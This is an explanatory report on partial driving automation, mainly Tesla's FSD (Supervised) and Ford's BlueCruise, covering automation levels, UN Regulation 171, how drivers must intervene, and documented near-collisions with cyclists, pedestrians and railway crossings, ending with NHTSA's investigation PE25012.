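# When drivers must step in: near-collisions with driver-assistance systems and the limits of human supervision

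## What is the driver of a partly automated car supposed to do?

A partly automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long stretches, while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays responsible for the driving. Engineers call this partial driving automation, or Level 2. Tesla's FSD (Supervised), formerly sold as Full Self-Driving, works on city streets and highways. Ford's BlueCruise is also a Level 2 system, and Ford lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. Neither system can handle every situation, so the driver has to brake, steer or accelerate when it makes a mistake. Any such action is called an intervention. Most interventions are probably routine, but occasionally one is all that keeps the car from hitting a pedestrian, a cyclist or a barrier.

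### Who does what, from Level 0 to Level 4

Driving consists of steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to hazards. Hazard detection is easy to overlook because a driver can do it for minutes without moving a hand or foot. For example, a driver spots a child at the kerb, judges that she may step out, and slows down before she does.

SAE International (2021), an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, sorts automated features by how they divide these tasks between person and machine. Its scale starts at Level 0, where the person does all the driving.

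| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to hazards | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver does both | Driver, with warnings or momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | System helps with one, driver does the other | Driver | Drive and supervise the system constantly |
| 2 | System does both, under supervision | Driver | Supervise constantly; steer, brake or accelerate as needed |
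| 3 | System does both | System, within set conditions | Drive when the system requests it |
| 4 | System does both | System, within set conditions | Nothing while the system is driving |

A Level 5 system, the top of the scale, would do what a Level 4 system does under all conditions.

The driver's role changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. At both levels the system steers and controls speed. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road the whole time, much as in manual driving, and act whenever something looks wrong. At Level 3 the system watches the road, and the driver waits for a takeover request, which is an alert to resume control. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor", Level 3 as the system driving while the person must be available on request, and Level 4 as "you ride".

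*Levels of Automation*, published by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, describes a Level 3 feature that drives at low speed in dense traffic on divided highways. The driver can stop watching the road until the traffic clears, when the feature's conditions no longer hold and the driver gets a takeover request. The Alliance's *Level 3 Automated Driving* adds that the driver must sometimes take over even if no request comes, for instance after a mechanical failure. These situations are rare and need not involve a fault in the automation.

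Level 2 systems also issue takeover requests. Tesla's owner's manual, in its chapter on *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a warning chime and the message "Take over immediately", which appears when the system cannot steer the car. But the driver cannot wait for a request, because a Level 2 system may head for an obstacle without any alert, which is called a silent failure. The driver has the same duty to act with or without an alert. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

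A level describes a feature and applies only while that feature is on, so one car can change level several times in a trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport crashes, documented such a trip in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). During about ten minutes of recorded driving before a fatal crash in San Antonio, a Ford switched back and forth between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and following distance, which makes it Level 1. Each switch changed how much of the driving the driver had to do by hand, but the driver had to watch the road throughout.

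### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

Every Level 2 system is eyes-on, which means the driver must watch the road. With a hands-on system, the driver must also keep hold of the wheel. With a hands-free system, the driver may let go but must be ready to grab the wheel again at once. Hands-free driving is easy to mistake for permission to look away, but only eyes-off systems, which start at Level 3, let the driver look elsewhere until they receive a request to take over.

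Tesla's instructions for FSD (Supervised) have shifted in emphasis from keeping hands on the wheel towards paying attention. In an earlier edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla called the system a hands-on feature and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Tesla now asks drivers to be fully attentive and ready to take over at all times, and reminds owners, "You are driving Model Y at all times." It tells drivers not to use handheld devices, to take particular care at blind corners, at intersections and in narrow spaces, and never to assume that the car will stop, or continue, at a given intersection. It also recommends that they practise disengaging the system somewhere without other road users.

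The company explains why it asks for all this in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, which warns that the car may suddenly make mistakes that require immediate intervention, and that it can swerve even when conditions look normal and straightforward. Most people would naturally concentrate only in difficult places, but the company's instructions require them to concentrate throughout the drive.

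Ford's BlueCruise has two modes, and the driver has to know which one is on. According to the NTSB, the hands-free mode of the 2022 Mustang Mach-E works only on certain limited-access highways that Ford has mapped in detail, at speeds up to 80 mph. The hands-required mode works on any type of road at up to 113 mph. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches to hands-required mode, and the driver must hold the wheel again. Different icons on the instrument panel mark the two modes. The driver must watch the road in both modes, since Ford's manual makes drivers responsible for "keeping your eyes on the road at all times".

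BMW also has European approval for hands-off motorway driving, combined with automated lane changes, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. RDW treats the BMW, Ford and Tesla systems alike as driver assistance. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) reports that RDW has approved a European version of FSD (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers in the Netherlands need not hold the wheel, but RDW requires them to keep their hands free to take it immediately and their eyes on the road, and they may not read a newspaper. RDW also cautions that the European and American versions run different software, so experience with one does not fully carry over to the other.

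### The driver's duty under UN Regulation 171

European approvals rely on rules that countries negotiate at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The central text for Level 2 is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect that September. It covers driver control assistance systems, UNECE's term for systems that give a driver sustained help with steering and speed control.

UNECE wrote the regulation for manufacturers and noted that it did not intend to set requirements for drivers. It assumed that the driver permanently monitors both the surroundings and the system, and always remains responsible for controlling the vehicle, even when the car starts a manoeuvre on its own. UNECE allows drivers to disengage from the driving task only with automated driving systems, at Levels 3 to 5.

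Manufacturers then have to build cars that hold the driver to this role. The original version of the regulation provides for several alerts, and each calls for a particular response:

- A hands-on request ends when the driver puts at least one hand on the steering wheel.
- An eyes-on request ends when the driver looks back at the road or at another area relevant to driving. The dashboard does not count.
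- A direct control alert instructs the driver to resume steering immediately, or both steering and speed control, without assistance.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to explain their systems' limits to customers, free of charge and in non-technical language. UNECE concedes that neither it nor an approval authority can guarantee that anyone reads or understands these materials. The arrangement depends on drivers understanding their role, but nobody checks that they do before their first trip.

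The rules on keeping hands on the wheel have since loosened. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that allow cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Governments adopted this second series of amendments in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Norway's representative had earlier voiced reservations that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres may bring assistance too close to full automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs reports from the working party. ETSC similarly complains that the car takes over more of the work while the human keeps all of the legal responsibility. The duty to watch the road is as strict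 as before, although the driver has less to do while watching.

### Automatic emergency braking is a separate function

A car with Level 2 automation usually also has automatic emergency braking, which UNECE requires in cars approved under Regulation 171. Because both systems can brake the car, people may mistake them for parts of one system.

Level 2 automation works continuously for as long as the driver leaves it on, whereas automatic emergency braking acts only when it calculates that a collision is imminent. According to the NTSB, the Mach-E's system applies the brakes if the driver does not respond adequately to a hazard, or adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. SAE International's magazine, SAE Update (2022), lists automatic emergency braking among the Level 0 features. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) explains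 that a momentary action does not count as driving automation because it does not change the driver's role.

Adaptive cruise control, which is part of BlueCruise, also slows the car for traffic ahead. It is meant to keep a set speed and following distance, and Ford warns in its manual that it is not a system for avoiding crashes. A Mach-E driver could switch emergency braking off for the rest of a trip and still use BlueCruise. In a Tesla, FSD (Supervised) disengages when emergency braking activates, which leaves the driver to steer a car that has just braked hard.

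Ford's account to the NTSB suggests that drivers can't rely on emergency braking as a safety net while watching the road less closely. The function brakes only when the car's radar and camera detect a hazard with high confidence, because false alarms are dangerous too. When the sensor data are doubtful, the car may not brake at all, and Level 2 automation often struggles at those same moments.

### One intervention, step by step

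Suppose a Tesla using FSD (Supervised) is approaching a stop sign at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph), and a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing 30 metres ahead. Tesla warns that in rare cases the system may not slow down properly for a stop sign. Suppose this is one of those cases, and no alert sounds.

Engineers measure the urgency of such a moment by time-to-collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the closing speed. Here it is 30 metres divided by 10 metres per second, or three seconds if the closing speed stays constant. If the driver spends one second working out what is happening, the gap shrinks by ten metres and two seconds remain.

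The driver first has to notice the problem, and there is little to see except that the car has not begun to slow where a careful driver would have. The driver then has to work out what the system is doing. It may be about to brake late or it may not brake at all, and the two look the same from the driver's seat for a while. Next, the driver has to decide whether to brake, steer around the pedestrian or give the system another moment. Tesla tells drivers never to rely on the car to stop, which is a reason not to wait. Finally, the driver has to move a foot to the brake pedal and press it. The system disengages (switches from active to inactive) only at this point, and the driver then has to steer as well as brake.

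Disengagement therefore comes at the end of a process that begins in the driver's mind. Drivers can also intervene without disengaging the system. A Tesla driver can press the accelerator lightly to help the car through an intersection while the system stays on, and BlueCruise remains active through small steering corrections as long as the car stays in its lane. UNECE permits this if the driver's input has priority, and it caps the force needed to override the steering at 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight.

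The seriousness of the episode at the stop sign depends on when the driver braked. Moderate braking is enough with two seconds left, but with one second left, only ten metres remain and the driver has to brake hard. That is a near-collision, an event in which only a late or forceful action prevented the crash. There is no sharp boundary, but a useful marker is UNECE's description of a risk of imminent collision, which exists when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can no longer prevent one. This car reaches that point with ten metres to go. Whether the driver intervenes early or late, the stop ends in the same disengagement.

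## What happened when assisted cars headed for pedestrians and cyclists?

In July 2026 a Tesla using FSD (Supervised) started to overtake the same cyclist four times on a Belgian street where the law bans cars from overtaking bicycles. The driver stopped it each time. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* quotes a summary in which the European Cyclists' Federation singled out the episode.

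### The Belgian road tests

johanna.be (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, organised the drive as part of a wider test of FSD in low-speed streets. It published the results that September in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse*, with a clip of repeated attempts to overtake a cyclist. That makes the evidence better than usual for this kind of episode, since there is a known software version, a written report and video.

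The testers drove a Model 3 for about 400 km over three days, using FSD version 14.2.2.6 in Standard mode, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026). They set the speed offset, which lets a driver raise the car's speed above the limit, to zero. They also switched off a second speed setting, called contextual maximum speed. These choices rule out the simplest explanation for any speeding, that the driver had asked for it.

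The test covered three kinds of street. The figures below come from johanna.be, as reported by Carscoops, Autoblog.nl (*Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*) and Landymore (2026, *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*).

| Type of street | Limit | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in Brussels | 30 km/h | Exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, at 44 km/h on average |
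| Home zones, where children may play across the whole street | 20 km/h | Exceeded the limit in 5 of 12, at 26 km/h on average |
| Cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists | 30 km/h | Displayed the wrong limit in all 6 and repeatedly began to overtake |

Most reports call 44 km/h the car's average speed, but Carscoops explains that it is the average of the car's highest speeds on each of the 16 stretches, so the car was usually going slower. But traffic sometimes held the car back. With no vehicle ahead and no red light, it exceeded the limit on 59% of stretches, and the average rose to about 46 km/h, according to Autoblog.nl.

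The car's cameras had often read the signs correctly. The 30 km/h limit appeared on the screen, but a few seconds later, with no new sign, the display changed to 50 km/h and the car adjusted its speed to match. The driver saw a wrong limit on roughly 90% of the 30 km/h stretches. The group also drove a Citroën C3 with an ordinary sign-reading system past seven of the signs, and the C3 identified all seven, while the Tesla got six wrong, Jalopnik reports. The C3 wasn't driving itself, so the comparison doesn't show how well another maker's Level 2 system would have handled the streets, but it does make it unlikely that the signs caused the Tesla's errors.

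Speeding matters here partly because it leaves the driver less time to intervene. Suppose a child steps into the road 14 metres ahead, and the driver takes one second to react before braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, the car stops in about 13 metres. From 44 km/h, it needs about 22 metres, so it is still doing around 40 km/h when it reaches the child. A driver who trusts the screen has no reason to slow down beforehand, because the screen shows 44 km/h as within the limit.

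The four aborted overtakes were not necessarily near-collisions, because a car can pass a cyclist illegally and still leave plenty of room. The driver also knew the law and was looking for mistakes, so probably stepped in earlier than an ordinary owner would have. Nobody can tell from the interventions how close the car would have come. The episode does show that the system repeated an error immediately after a human had corrected it.

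The test also involved only one car, one software version and Belgian roads chosen because pedestrians and cyclists are especially exposed there, so we can't use it to estimate how often FSD makes these errors across Europe.

### How Tesla and the authorities responded

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). Earlier in September, before johanna.be published its findings, Tesla had released figures for Europe in which FSD drove at or below the speed of surrounding traffic 98% of the time, as ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) reports.

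That claim and the Belgian results can both be true. If everyone on a street does 45 in a 30 zone, a Tesla doing 44 is slower than the traffic and still well over the limit. But keeping pace with other cars can't fully explain the speeding in Brussels, since the car sped more often when it had nothing in front of it.

Johanna.be had sent its report to the Flemish ministry and to RDW, and asked both to reconsider their approvals. RDW told Reuters that it would assess the report in context, according to Carscoops. RDW had already done its own testing, and its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 test runs. Ministry spokesperson Xavier Lesenne called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time and said that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", The Straits Times reports.

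Flemish officials had seen similar problems during testing. On the day in June that the mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, approved FSD, she received an opinion from her own administration warning that the software had repeatedly misinterpreted road signs, lane markings and level crossings. In several cases this led to a traffic violation or forced the driver to intervene, according to The Brussels Times' *Self-driving Teslas approved for Flemish roads despite safety concerns*. De Ridder replied that press coverage of the opinion was slanted. She cited low accident rates over billions of kilometres, though traffic researchers interviewed by Reuters dispute how Tesla calculates such rates. She also said that the complaint she hears most is that the system drives too defensively.

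Her office also confirmed one crash, which happened after a driver took over the steering, a manoeuvre that drivers can get wrong. The driver was on a roundabout and wanted to turn off earlier than the system was going to, and the car hit a stationary vehicle at low speed.

ETSC (2026) reports that Denmark approved FSD on the same day as Belgium, even though FDM, the Danish motoring association, said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. Authorities generally answer that the driver should correct such errors. When an interviewer asked Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who manages type approvals at RDW, about Teslas that turn onto cycle paths, he said that a driver really can intervene, according to Autoblog.nl's *Moet je niet juist meer opletten met Tesla FSD aan?*. He is probably right about a car turning slowly onto a cycle path, but his answer is less convincing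 when the error is in a speed limit that the driver has just read off the car's own screen.

### Other filmed encounters

On 3 May 2024, a Tesla owner who posts online as FixorFkit was using FSD on a country road behind a cyclist. Tangermann writes in *Self-Driving Tesla Almost Crashes Head-on Into Police Car* that the car moved into the opposite lane to pass the cyclist just as a police car approached. The owner yanked the steering wheel and brought the car back behind the cyclist.

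The owner's dashcam footage is good evidence that the car crossed into the wrong lane and came back. The claim that FSD was steering rests on his own account, and Tangermann gives neither the software version nor the distance to the police car. Still, this is a clearer near-collision than anything in the Belgian tests, because the police car was approaching and the driver had to act forcefully. His intervention protected more people than the cyclist, since braking alone would have left him in the wrong lane in front of the police car.

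Episodes like this go back to the early test versions of FSD, which Tesla released to selected owners as a beta. In 2021 the YouTube channel AI Addict published an uninterrupted, roughly half-hour drive around San Jose, California, with FSD Beta 8.2. The car headed for a row of pylons that separated the road from space for bicycles and pedestrians, and according to Vice, it would have run over the pylons if the driver had not intervened. No pedestrian or cyclist was involved, as far as Vice describes it. On the same drive, the car tried to follow railway tracks and cut off another vehicle, nearly causing a crash.

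Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told users of the next major version, beta 9, that it would have unknown issues and asked them to "please be paranoid". Jake Fisher, who runs car testing at Consumer Reports, said the videos those users posted did not show a system that made driving safer or even less stressful, and that customers were paying to be test engineers.

The software has changed a great deal since then, so the beta videos are poor evidence about today's cars, but Forbes found a related error in a later test. During a 90-minute drive in Los Angeles in 2025, a 2024 Model Y with FSD 13.2.9 failed to slow down at a signalled crossing with pedestrians, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *Forbes je testirao Teslin nanoviji softver za potpuno samostalnu vožnju*. One journalist's description of one drive is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish how near the pedestrians were or whether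 the car would have braked late.

The Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against unsafe software, tested a Tesla with a child-sized dummy near a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop sign out. The Tesla drove past the bus and hit the dummy eight times in a row, according to Monitor's *Tesla na testu avtonomne vožnje zapeljala mimo šolskega avtobusa*. Unlike road footage, these tests show what the car does when nobody intervenes. However, the organisers picked the scenario, and they wanted to make a point. The eight failures show that the error was repeatable in that set-up, but not how common it is on real school runs.

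### What Tesla's own reviewers saw

Owners post videos of only a fraction of what happens on the road. Tesla collects far more video from its customers' cars, and its data labelers watch the clips and annotate good and bad driving so that engineers can improve the software. Nine former labelers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer spoke to Reuters for a 2026 investigation, which Telegraph India carried.

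Two of the former employees remembered clips from 2025 in which Teslas using FSD nearly hit children. Another two said they had seen drivers take over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. One person described a car that drove into a construction zone and nearly struck workers. Three employees said Tesla had a team in Palo Alto, California, that focused on near-misses with pedestrians, and one of them said colleagues called it the "trauma team".

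The crosswalk accounts are the closest real match to the imagined pedestrian at the stop sign, because in both cases the system fails without warning and an attentive driver has almost no time to react. They are also the weakest evidence in one respect, because Reuters did not see the videos. Readers have only the former employees' memory of them, without dates, places or software versions for individual clips. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Several people independently described the same kind of failure, so it is unlikely that they all misremembered, but some details may well be wrong.

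We also can't tell from the accounts how often such near-misses happen. Labelers see only the clips Tesla assigns them, and engineers restricted access to the pedestrian footage, although some of it still reached other teams. A labeler could therefore have seen an unusually bad sample or missed the worst cases. Seven of the former labelers told Reuters they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, but people whose job is to watch failures may overestimate how common failures are.

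Tesla's use of a specialised team suggests that it received enough of these clips to need one. The company could settle much of the question by publishing the number of clips and the kilometres of driving they come from.

### Why so few of the cases involve other makers

Comparable footage of other makers' Level 2 systems is scarce, probably partly because people use them on different roads. Ford drivers can go hands-free only on highways, where there are hardly any cyclists or pedestrians. FSD drives through residential streets and junctions, and many owners film it. Ford drivers who use BlueCruise's hands-required mode in town could in principle also find their car heading for a pedestrian or cyclist.

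A lack of filmed near-collisions is weak evidence that other makers' systems are better than FSD at avoiding pedestrians. The systems most like FSD are in China, and few people have tried both. Dick Helders, who filmed one of the first FSD drives in the Netherlands, is one of the few who have also driven VLA 2.0, from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, according to CleanTechnica's *Netherlands FSD Drive Raises Questions* (2026). The best-known pedestrian death involving another company's technology, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, involved an Uber test vehicle rather than a Level 2 system on sale to the public.

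### When the system reacted first

Some clips show driver assistance responding well. In one, posted to a Reddit forum for FSD users in 2026, a pedestrian is about to cross a neighbourhood street. A Tesla using FSD starts to slow before the person steps out. A BMW with a human driver keeps going, the pedestrian hops back, and the Tesla stops to let the person cross. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD mocks BMW human driver* presents this as proof that FSD can read a pedestrian's intentions.

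The clip seems to show the Tesla braking early and correctly, which FSD failed to do in the crosswalk clips that the labelers described. It's less clear that the system prevented a collision, because the Tesla's driver may also have noticed the pedestrian and been ready to brake; the person who failed to react was in the other car. The clip also reached the public through an owners' forum and an outlet enthusiastic about Tesla, both of which favour clips that make Tesla look good. Accidental selection can work just as strongly in the opposite direction, since a frightening clip spreads further than one of a car stopping at a crossing.

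After a reviewer named Knight warned that Autopilot detected cyclists unreliably, Fortune (2017) found no reported case of a Tesla on Autopilot hitting one. Fortune also cited a Wall Street Journal article in which a driver credited his car with avoiding a texting cyclist who had suddenly veered into its path. It mentions no video of the incident and relies on the driver's account.

The most convincing evidence in the system's favour comes from critics with no reason to flatter Tesla. Across a whole test rather than one hand-picked moment, johanna.be found that FSD generally drove cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists and often yielded to them. The European Cyclists' Federation, which wants tougher oversight, noted that the car even slowed for a sleepy cat.

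The same car on the same trip gave way to people at crossings and then started to overtake a cyclist where the law forbids it. These may be different skills, because detecting a person in the road is largely a matter of perception, while not overtaking in a cycle street requires the system to apply a local rule. A supervising driver may naturally relax after the car stops at a few zebra crossings, but those stops are little evidence of what it will do in the next cycle street.

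### How early could a driver have noticed?

Drivers could notice some of these errors much earlier than others, and misread rules earliest of all. A driver in a Brussels 30 zone could compare the sign with the number on the screen well before any child or cyclist appeared. Some of these errors also recur in the same places, so a driver can learn to expect them. In a 100-day Australian trial described by the University of Queensland (2026), FSD weaved from side to side almost every time it came to a particular small bridge, and had trouble with time-restricted speed limits near schools. In the Belgian cycle street, the driver may have been surprised when the car first tried to overtake, but must have expected it by the fourth attempt.

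The first sign of an overtake is the car starting to move sideways. The time the driver then has to react depends mostly on the closing speed. A car at 30 km/h gains on a cyclist at 18 km/h by only 3.3 metres per second, so it takes six seconds to close a 20-metre gap. On a country road, the speeds of two oncoming cars add up. Two cars 120 metres apart, each travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), will meet in three seconds. FixorFkit could presumably see the police car before his own car pulled out. A driver who looks ahead for oncoming traffic can have a hand ready on the wheel, but one who watches only the cyclist will probably notice the danger too late.

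Drivers get the least warning when the system fails to brake, as in the stop-sign example. A careful driver approaching an occupied crosswalk at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared would start about 30 metres away, so nothing looks wrong until then. At 18 metres, the car must brake at about 5 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is the threshold for an imminent collision under UNECE's definition. The car covers the 12 metres between these two points in 0.9 seconds.

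The drivers in the labelers' crosswalk clips may therefore have been paying full attention and still have taken over at the last second. Waiting to see whether the car will brake is reasonable when it usually does, but waiting uses up most of the available time. To keep a comfortable margin, a driver would have to keep a foot over the brake at every occupied crossing and press it as soon as the car was slightly late to slow down, even though the car would often have been about to stop on its own.

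## What happened when assisted cars headed for crossing gates, barriers and water?

A closed railway crossing should be one of the easier hazards for a supervising driver. Lights flash, a gate usually comes down and the train sounds its horn, so the driver gets a warning even if the car gives none. But Tesla owners have reported since at least 2023 that FSD keeps driving towards closed crossings. Most seem to have braked in time, but some cars have hit the gate, and a train has hit at least one car.

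### What NBC News found

In September 2025 NBC News published an investigation of FSD at railway crossings. Its reporters interviewed six drivers who had had problems there, four of whom supplied videos, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Futurism reports that NBC found seven more videos online, the earliest from June 2023, but that the people who had posted them declined to be interviewed. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* reports that NBC also found more than 40 accounts of such failures on social media.

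The drivers gave similar accounts. In *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn* (Baio, 2025), owners said their cars had missed warnings including flashing lights, crossing signs and lowered arms. One online video came from a test ride in a Tesla robotaxi, whose rider said an employee in the front seat had to step in.

Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' May Fail To Stop At Railroad Crossings* reports that Italo Frigoli's 2025 Model Y, which has Tesla's HW4 computer, tried to drive through a closed crossing in North Texas, and he slammed on the brakes. NBC reporters reviewed his video, which supported his account, and then joined him for a second drive. The software again failed to detect an oncoming train, according to Newser's *Drivers Report Problems With Teslas, Railroad Crossings* (2025).

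That second drive is stronger evidence than another dozen posts would be, because neither a bad memory nor a driver forgetting to switch the system on can explain it. The accounts from the four drivers with videos are the next strongest. The social media accounts are much weaker, since a post can't establish that FSD was on. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the problem is real and affects more than a few cars, but we can't tell from it what share of closed crossings FSD gets wrong.

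Nobody outside Tesla knows the cause. According to Carscoops, some experts suspected that the company had trained the software on too few examples of the many crossing layouts. That would fit the warning from Flemish officials, who found that FSD also misread level crossings in Europe, where the signs are different.

The crossing crash with the best data happened before NBC's investigation. In Ohio in 2024, a Tesla on FSD went through an active crossing arm and skidded off the road near an oncoming train. The driver, Doty, gave NBC a crash report generated by Tesla. According to NBC San Diego, the report shows that the car held about 60 mph in FSD until Doty slammed on the brakes and turned the wheel, and that the system had detected his hands on the wheel just beforehand. There is therefore little doubt that FSD was driving and that Doty intervened, but too late to miss the gate. The signals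 had been flashing for several seconds. Doty estimated that he had already driven 20,000 miles with the feature on.

### Three crossings in 2026

On 8 March 2026 Laushi Liu posted dashcam footage from his Model 3 near West Covina, California. According to Jalopnik's *Stopping Safely At A Railroad Crossing Still Too Much*, the car turned onto a road with a railway crossing and drove towards it as the arms came down. It went through the arms at 23 mph. Electrek wrote that the footage showed no sign of the car detecting the arms or trying to slow down, and that Liu appeared to brake at around the moment of impact. He got clear of the tracks before the train came.

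The video is good evidence of the car's speed, the impact and the lack of braking beforehand. It doesn't show which version of FSD the car was running, and Electrek was still waiting for Liu to say when it published. The arms were moving as the car approached, so he had less time to react than if the gate had already been down, though crossing lights normally start flashing before the arms move.

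The next case, in Plano, Texas, is harder to reconstruct. Joshua Brown told the video agency Storyful that his Tesla had stopped at a crossing with the arm down, the lights flashing and a train in the distance. He expected to wait at least a minute. Then, he said, the car accelerated by itself without warning, and he needed a full second to react. He floored the accelerator rather than braking, to get across before the train. The car smashed through the arm and cleared the rails. The train passed less than two seconds later, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train*.

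Accounts of the episode differ on whether FSD was already on while the car waited at the gate. Electrek concluded from the video that FSD was visibly active and started the car moving. Brown also said that after he braked on the far side, the touchscreen showed a message that Autopilot had disengaged, with a prompt for him to explain what had happened. If he remembers that correctly, some form of automation was on until he braked, because pressing the accelerator doesn't necessarily switch a Tesla's system off. However, the message doesn't show when he had switched it on.

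The order of events is also uncertain. By Brown's account, he floored the accelerator before the car hit the arm, so his pressing the pedal at least partly caused the impact. Electrek says he pressed it when the car was already crossing the railway. A log from the car would record when the system was on and when the driver pressed each pedal, but Electrek's article cites none. The video shows that the car went through a lowered gate just ahead of a train, and it supports the claim that FSD was on, but the main evidence for whether Brown or FSD started the car moving is Brown's own account.

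If Brown's estimate of his reaction time is right, braking instead of accelerating might well have kept him off the rails. A car that pulls away from rest at 3 metres per second squared travels only 1.5 metres in the first second, and hard braking would stop it within another metre. But braking late risked stopping the car on the tracks, where braking no longer helps, and he had to decide in a moment. Another driver, in Santa Monica in January 2025, ran a red light to escape from the tracks, according to Jalopnik. In eastern Pennsylvania the same year, FSD steered a car onto the tracks, and the driver and passengers got out before a train hit it.

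Tesla began releasing FSD version 14.3 the day after Brown's escape. The company promised better handling of unusual objects that hang or lean into the car's path. Some observers took this as a reference to crossing arms, although Tesla didn't mention them.

In late August a Tesla running a later version of that software approached a crossing where the lights were flashing and a train could be seen and heard. Its driver, the car journalist and podcast host Lei Xing, posted dashcam video of the incident. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the car was doing 9 mph with the "Self-Driving" indicator active. It slowed, then tried to cross just as the train was coming, and Xing braked. He confirmed that the software was version 14.3.7, Tesla's newest at the time.

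This is the best documented of the three 2026 cases, because the footage shows the system's status and the driver named the software version. It is also the only one in which the driver prevented an impact altogether. Xing was right not to wait, although the car might conceivably have stopped by itself at the last moment.

His low speed helped a lot. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 5 metres to stop from 9 mph. The same driver needs about 17 metres from Liu's 23 mph and about 72 metres from Doty's 60 mph. At 60 mph, the driver has to recognise the problem while the car is still nearly three seconds from the gate.

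The August case also suggests that better object detection may not be enough. A system could learn to avoid every lowered gate arm in its path and still ignore the flashing lights, which mean the car must stop even while the road ahead looks clear.

### A boat ramp, a bollard and other makers

Electrek's account of the West Covina crash mentions a video that spread in February 2026 of FSD driving a Tesla down a boat ramp toward a lake. The driver braked before the car reached the water. The error reportedly recurred at night but not by day.

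That difference suggests that lighting mattered, perhaps because dark water beyond a paved ramp can look like more road. With only a few passes in each condition, the difference could also be due to chance. But a driver who had tried the ramp in daylight would have concluded that the car handled it correctly, which was not true after dark.

FSD has also hit smaller fixed objects. In early 2022 AI Addict, the YouTube channel that had filmed the near miss with pylons in San Jose, published a clip of a later beta version hitting a bollard beside a bicycle lane in the same city. The driver was testing the system and expected mistakes, but the car still hit the bollard. Nobody was hurt. A bollard is narrow and stands close to the car's intended path, so a small steering error is enough to hit it, and the driver gets very little warning.

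Comparable railway cases involving other makers' systems are hard to find, but that doesn't show those systems would stop for a train. Drivers using Ford's BlueCruise rarely reach a level crossing with their hands off the wheel, because the highways where Ford allows hands-free driving generally have none. The known serious crashes involving other makers' systems happened in other settings. Fords hit stopped vehicles on highways, and a Xiaomi in China hit a barrier seconds after the system alerted its driver.

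### From the senators' letter to PE25012

US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal responded to NBC's findings within two weeks. In a letter of 29 September 2025, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), they urged NHTSA to open a formal investigation into FSD at railway crossings. They argued that an error there is worse than a missed sign or an illegal lane change because a collision with a train can kill people both in the car and on the train. NHTSA had told NBC that it knew of the incidents and was in contact with Tesla, a response the senators called "deeply insufficient". They also wanted the agency to consider restricting FSD to the roads and weather it was designed for, and requiring Tesla to rename the system.

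NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 eight days later. It was broader than the senators had asked for and, at first, focused less on trains. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), describes an investigation into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged, mainly running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It lists railway crossings only among other places where such behaviour might arise. NHTSA attributed the decision to investigate to owners' complaints, crash reports and media reports, and didn't mention the letter.

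The investigation covers about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and counted 23 injuries and no deaths. The main groups were:

- **Red lights:** 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports. Four of the six crashes caused injuries.
- **Wrong side of the road or wrong way:** 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports.
- **Wrong lane at an intersection**, such as going straight on from a turn-only lane: six complaints, one media report and four crash reports.

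These figures overlap because some complaints allege more than one kind of error. Manufacturers filed the crash reports under the Standing General Order, a US rule that requires them to report certain crashes involving automated or assisted driving.

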